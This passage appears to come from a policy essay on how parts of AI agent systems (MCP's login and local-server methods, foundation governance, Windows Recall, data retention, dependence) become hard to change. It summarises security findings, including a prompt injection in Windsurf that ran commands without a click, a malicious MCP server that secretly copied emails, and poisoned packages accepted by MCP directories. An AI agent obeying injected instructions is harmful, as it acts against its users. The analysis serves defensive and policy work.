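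The November 2025 version recommended a different method, in which the software points the server to a public file about itself, so the server can check which web domain the software comes from. It kept the old method as a fallback so that existing software would still work. In July 2026 the maintainers deprecated the old method, meaning that new software should not use it and that they intend to remove it.

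Removing features from MCP has become much slower as the protocol has grown. In 2025 the maintainers added a feature for bundling several requests together and removed it twelve weeks later. Delimarsky (2026) proposed in *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* that deprecated features stay for at least twelve months, and the project adopted the rule. The maintainers therefore can't normally remove the old login method before 28 July 2027, 28 months after it arrived. They can cut the wait to 90 days if a feature poses an active security risk that nobody can fix in place. Even after a removal, a server's owner can keep running the old version, as many owners of small mail servers did.

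The standard is still far from fixed, however. The July version removed the opening exchange and the sessions that earlier versions relied on, at a time when the project's main software kits had close to half a billion downloads a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated systems probably account for most of those downloads, but the number of affected programs must still be large. Developers had asked for the change because it makes servers easier to run at scale.

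### A fix that would have broken existing servers

A proposal to change how MCP starts local servers was less successful. Agent software starts a tool server on the user's own computer by running a command from a settings file. The official software kits pass that command to the operating system without checking it, so anyone who can alter the file can run any program. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* described this in April 2026 as a critical flaw at the core of MCP. The company proposed that the kits start only servers with a verified description, or run only commands on an approved list.

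Computing's *Flaw in Anthropic’s MCP putting 200k servers at risk, researchers claim* reported that Anthropic declined, calling the behaviour "expected". Anthropic's position was that whoever builds the application should check the input. Bucknall and colleagues point out that requiring verified descriptions would have stopped every existing local server from starting until its author published one.

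OX Security sells protection against this problem, so it has an interest in making it sound large. Another security company, ARMO, replied that Jupyter, a program popular with data scientists, has started commands from settings files since about 2015 without anyone calling it a critical flaw. That is a fair point about ordinary software, where the computer's owner writes the settings, but it is weaker for agents, which read text from strangers and may be able to edit files. OX Security reported that in Windsurf, an AI programming tool, a prompt injection could run commands on the user's computer without the user clicking anything.

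The two decisions suggest that MCP's maintainers will break existing software when doing so helps developers, but are less willing when it only improves security. The comparison is slightly unfair, since the maintainers don't accept that the April report described a flaw, and the July version did tighten several login rules. Bucknall and colleagues also say they have shown only that the conditions for a security deficit in MCP exist, not that it already has one. Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that it has one in its login methods, though the maintainers are already replacing that part.

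### Who controls the standard

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it had set up with other companies under the Linux Foundation, a body that looks after open-source projects. Eight companies, the most the charter allows, have the top level of membership: Amazon's cloud business AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Agentic AI Foundation lists this membership at $350,000 and marks it "Not Available".

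Each of the eight top-level members appoints one person to the governing board, and members at the next level share a single seat. The foundation had 247 member organisations by August 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026), so about 3% of members fill eight of the nine seats. The eight also chair the foundation's working groups, including the one on security and privacy. For the first three years, the companies that contributed the founding projects (Anthropic, Block and OpenAI) can veto changes to the charter.

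MCP has two lead maintainers, appointed for life. Only they can propose changes to how the project is governed, and contributors cannot remove them. By contrast, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains most of the internet's protocols, fills its leadership positions through a committee of ten randomly chosen volunteers, and another such committee can remove a leader. The IETF is less open in practice than this sounds, since the most influential tenth of its contributors wrote between 32% and 42% of its draft standards from 2010 to 2019.

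Concentrated control makes some repairs easier, as it did for ARPANET's change of protocol and the browser makers' push for web encryption. Eight companies that agree on a safer version of MCP could make a similar change. Bucknall and colleagues accept this, but warn that the same companies could block a security measure that didn't suit them. They do not claim that anyone has abused this power.

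Dissatisfied developers can copy MCP and start a rival, but most of the companies that might back one already belong to the foundation. The iPhone's App Store is the closest earlier case, because Apple allowed rival stores in Europe only when a law required it. If MCP becomes as hard to avoid, regulation may be the only way to change who runs it.

### What an agent may read on a device

A phone app can read only what the phone's permissions allow, but a program on a Windows computer has traditionally been able to read most of its user's files. An agent installed on Windows has the same access. TechRadar's *Huge changes are coming to Windows 11 privacy* reported in August 2026 that Microsoft was introducing per-app permissions for all Windows software. Apple built such limits into the iPhone before outside apps existed. Microsoft has to add them to a system with decades of programs that were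 written to have full access, much as Apple did with the Mac.

Early criticism led Microsoft to improve the security of Recall, a Windows 11 feature that takes a screenshot every few seconds and lets the user search everything that has appeared on the screen. Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 for release the following month. Researchers found that a test version stored its database unencrypted, so any program on the computer could copy it. Microsoft postponed the release, encrypted the database, required users to confirm their identity, and left the feature off by default. It released Recall to the public in April 2025.

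The changes delayed Microsoft by about ten months, but it spent almost nothing on repairs because hardly anyone had the feature yet. Researchers prompted the changes, without any order from a regulator, by publishing their findings before the release date, when bad publicity threatened the launch of a new line of computers.

Other companies didn't trust the new version either. In May 2025 the messaging app Signal began hiding its windows from Recall by default, using a setting meant to stop people from copying films. Signal said Microsoft had given app makers no proper way to opt out, and warned that the workaround could interfere with screen readers for blind users. The web browser Brave and the ad blocker AdGuard also began blocking Recall that summer. These measures protect the other people in a conversation, who otherwise couldn't stop someone's computer from photographing their messages.

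The redesign has proved only partly secure. The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster* reported in September 2026 that a researcher who had broken into the original version had also broken into the new one, using an ordinary Windows login and no special rights. Microsoft answered that the feature was working as designed. Fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers could run Recall at that point, so Microsoft can probably still change it. That may not be true for long, because *Windows 11* (2026), a German news report from November, said that Microsoft apparently planned to bring Recall to more computers after making some changes.

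Microsoft is also testing a milder alternative, an app that remembers only what the user chooses to save (Huculak, 2026, *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*). Users have to install it themselves, according to TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall*, but the first reactions were mostly hostile.

Criticism of Recall led Microsoft to change its design, but it did not stop others from building similar products. *Mac users can now let ChatGPT remember their computer activity*, in Windows Central, reported that OpenAI gave ChatGPT on Mac computers a feature in August 2026 that remembers what the user does. A permission enforced by the operating system would have applied to later products too.

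Microsoft, in its answer about Recall, and Anthropic, in its answer about local servers, both treat any program that runs with the user's rights as trustworthy. That used to be a reasonable assumption, because such a program did what its author had written. An agent may instead follow instructions in a stranger's email.

### The models' weakness to prompt injection

Although the model is the easiest part of an agent to replace, it is the hardest to repair, because every possible replacement has the same weakness. The tasks people give to agents become hard to change. A firm that lets an agent pay invoices will reorganise its accounts department around that, and will be reluctant a year later to limit the agent to reading them.

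Limits outside the model are the most promising protection, because they still work after a successful attack, as the iPhone's sandbox did against the infected apps of 2015. A mail agent without permission to delete messages can't delete them, whatever it reads.

Asking the user to confirm each action is a weaker protection, although the current version of MCP makes it easier by letting a tool pause mid-task to ask for approval, for example before deleting data. MCP's rules already require users to "explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". Android's early permission screens show how unrealistic that is. In 2011, 17% of Android users looked at permissions. At that rate, the owner of an agent that asked for approval 40 times a day would look at about seven of the requests. Confirmation is more likely to work if an agent asks only about the few actions that nobody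 can reverse.

### What agents remember

An agent becomes more useful as it learns its owner's contacts, habits and past requests, so its maker has a reason to keep everything. Once later features depend on the stored data, deleting it makes the product worse. Data already used to train a model is even harder to withdraw, as the case over Amazon's recordings of children showed.

AI companies were already changing these defaults in 2025. That autumn Anthropic asked users of its consumer chatbot whether it could train on their conversations, with the switch already set to "yes". It said it would keep conversations for up to five years if users left the switch on, and for 30 days if they turned it off. For more than four months that year, the court hearing the New York Times's copyright case made OpenAI keep chats that users had deleted. A company's promise to delete data can therefore be changed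 by the company or overridden by a court.

In 2019, when Siri already had hundreds of millions of users, Apple decided to keep recordings only from people who opted in, and it still followed that policy more than five years later. This is the most encouraging comparison for AI agents. It suggests that retention defaults may stay changeable longer than most parts of an agent, provided that the company doesn't depend on the data. Amazon's example is less encouraging, because it withdrew on-device processing and said its new AI features needed the cloud.

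### Dependence on agents

People and firms may also become unable to manage without agents, whichever product they use. Kim, Lee and colleagues call this "AI lock-in" in *Position*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. They mean a reliance so heavy that people lose skills and can no longer work independently, which leaves them exposed when an AI system fails or someone tampers with it. They think this is already beginning for individuals, societies and countries, and that service failures or conflicts between states could make it much worse. Their argument uses scenarios, so it is better evidence of how dependence could grow than of how far it has gone.

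If a firm no longer has anyone who can do its bookkeeping, switching to another supplier's agent doesn't restore that skill, and the remaining staff would have to learn the work again. This differs from the lock-in of a keyboard or a telephone network, where people keep a worse design because changing it is expensive.

There is little evidence of how common this is. Honeycomb, which makes software for monitoring computer systems, said in July 2026 that agents made nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service each month. Agents are clearly doing some work that people used to do, but Honeycomb's customers could presumably still type the queries themselves. A better test would be to switch the agents off for a day and see what stops working.

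Dependence on one supplier is easier to prevent. MCP could let a firm change its model and keep its tools, much as the shared email standard lets an organisation change its provider and keep its addresses. That would make it easier to leave any company that uses MCP, though MCP itself would become harder to replace. The International Criminal Court had twenty months between the sanctions on its prosecutor and the sanctions on the whole court, and used that time to replace Microsoft's software. A firm may get no such notice before its agent provider cuts it off.

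### Signs that a part has hardened

| Part | Sign that it is hard to change | Seen by December 2026? | What worked in a similar case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection standard | Maintainers reject a security fix that would break existing servers | Arguably, for local servers | Browser makers changed a default |
| Control of the standard | The founders keep their veto after three years | Too early to tell | The EU forced Apple to open the iPhone to other stores |
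| Device permissions | Popular programs stop working when users limit what they can read | Likely on Windows, much less on phones | Apple set limits before outside apps existed |
| Weakness to prompt injection | Firms give agents riskier tasks while attacks still succeed | Yes, in many firms | The iPhone's sandbox contained infected apps |
| Data retention | A maker withdraws a privacy option, saying new features need the data | Yes, for Amazon's speakers | Apple kept recordings only from people who opted in |
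| Dependence | Work stops when the agent does | Nobody has measured it | Organisations kept their own email domains |

The table suggests that agents' permissions and tasks are becoming fixed faster than the software itself. The maintainers rewrote much of MCP in July 2026, but a software update can't make a firm take back the tasks it has given to agents.

### Measures that could work now

Bucknall and colleagues draw three proposals from the events that sped up web encryption. The first is a free, automatic check of MCP servers. Such a check could easily find a server with no login, but a malicious server would be harder to detect. For example, an unofficial server for the email service Postmark would have passed in each of its first 15 versions, which behaved properly, before it began secretly copying users' emails to an outside address.

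Checking packages is still worthwhile because the current standard is low. OX Security got a malicious test package into 9 of the 11 MCP directories it tried, and the official directory has put off scanning source code until a later version.

The second proposal is for the official software kits to warn users when an agent connects to an unverified server. MCP has a similar rule for apps that install local servers with one click, which, according to the security firm Cantina, must show the exact command, mark it as potentially dangerous, and ask for approval. A programmer may notice something wrong with the command, but most other people won't. Browser warnings did better partly because they drove visitors away from unencrypted sites, which gave the owners a reason to encrypt them. A warning about an MCP server would also have to drive users away from the server.

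The third proposal, requirements from large buyers, looks stronger than the first two, judging by the payment card industry's rule on encryption and the big mailbox providers' rules for bulk senders. If a few large agent makers announced a date after which their products would refuse the old MCP login, most server owners would probably switch. Small developers would find switching harder than large ones, as operators of small mail servers did. Buyers also need a safe method to require, which now exists for logins but not for prompt injection.

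Liability would help with a different problem: everyone involved in an agent passes responsibility to somebody else. Anthropic says that application developers must check the commands they run. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's security page makes whoever runs a local server with reduced rights responsible for isolating it. MCP's rules on consent leave the rest to the user, who is least able to judge the risk. British bank customers were in much the same position when they had to bear the cost of cash-machine fraud.

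Making the company that sells an agent liable for unauthorised payments or deletions would give it a reason to set sensible limits, without a regulator having to choose the technology. But many MCP servers are written by volunteers who couldn't pay damages, and the small settlements over smart speakers show how hard it is to put a monetary value on lost privacy. Liability would probably work best for financial losses. It might also lead some companies to withdraw useful features, though that would be right if a feature did more harm than good.

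Makers can limit AI agents before deployment with existing technology. They can ship an agent with its sandbox on, no access to the user's bank account, and no power to delete anything. In the earlier comparison, this is an early action that does little harm if it proves wrong, because an update can lift a limit that is too strict. Users may lift limits too soon, but default settings still matter a great deal, as OpenClaw showed when it left owners to switch on the sandbox themselves.

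Bommasani and colleagues propose complementary measures, including outside testing of AI systems and a process for reporting harmful incidents. They want legislators to define which companies a rule covers by setting thresholds on a metric, such as computing power or number of users, and to be able to replace the metric if it stops making sense. For agents, the number of users who have connected a mailbox or a bank account would probably be a better metric than computing power.

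### The case against fixing rules now

MCP's history is the best argument against detailed early rules. If a legislature had required every agent to use a secure login in spring 2025, and had copied the method that the standard then recommended, the law would have required dynamic client registration, the method with flaws in 96.6% of the servers tested. The maintainers preferred another method within eight months, but the law might have taken years to amend. Similarly, the OSI mandates failed because governments had backed a design before anyone knew whether it worked well.

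Supporters of waiting can also argue that agents are changing faster than networks did in the 1980s. According to Delimarsky, MCP's maintainers were reluctant to promise support for old features for much longer than a year because the field moves quickly. A rule written for today's agents might also favour the eight companies that already have the staff to comply with it.

This is a strong argument against laws that name a technique, but a much weaker one against liability, incident reporting or limits on what an agent may do without approval. None of these would have needed rewriting when the login method changed. For example, a rule that an agent must get approval, enforced outside the model, before sending money would apply equally to last year's agents and next year's. Such a rule could still fail, for instance if it required so many approvals that people stopped reading the requests.

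A design can also become hard to change while regulators wait. No law set how MCP starts local servers, but by April 2026 many servers relied on the existing method, and the proposed fix would have broken all of them.
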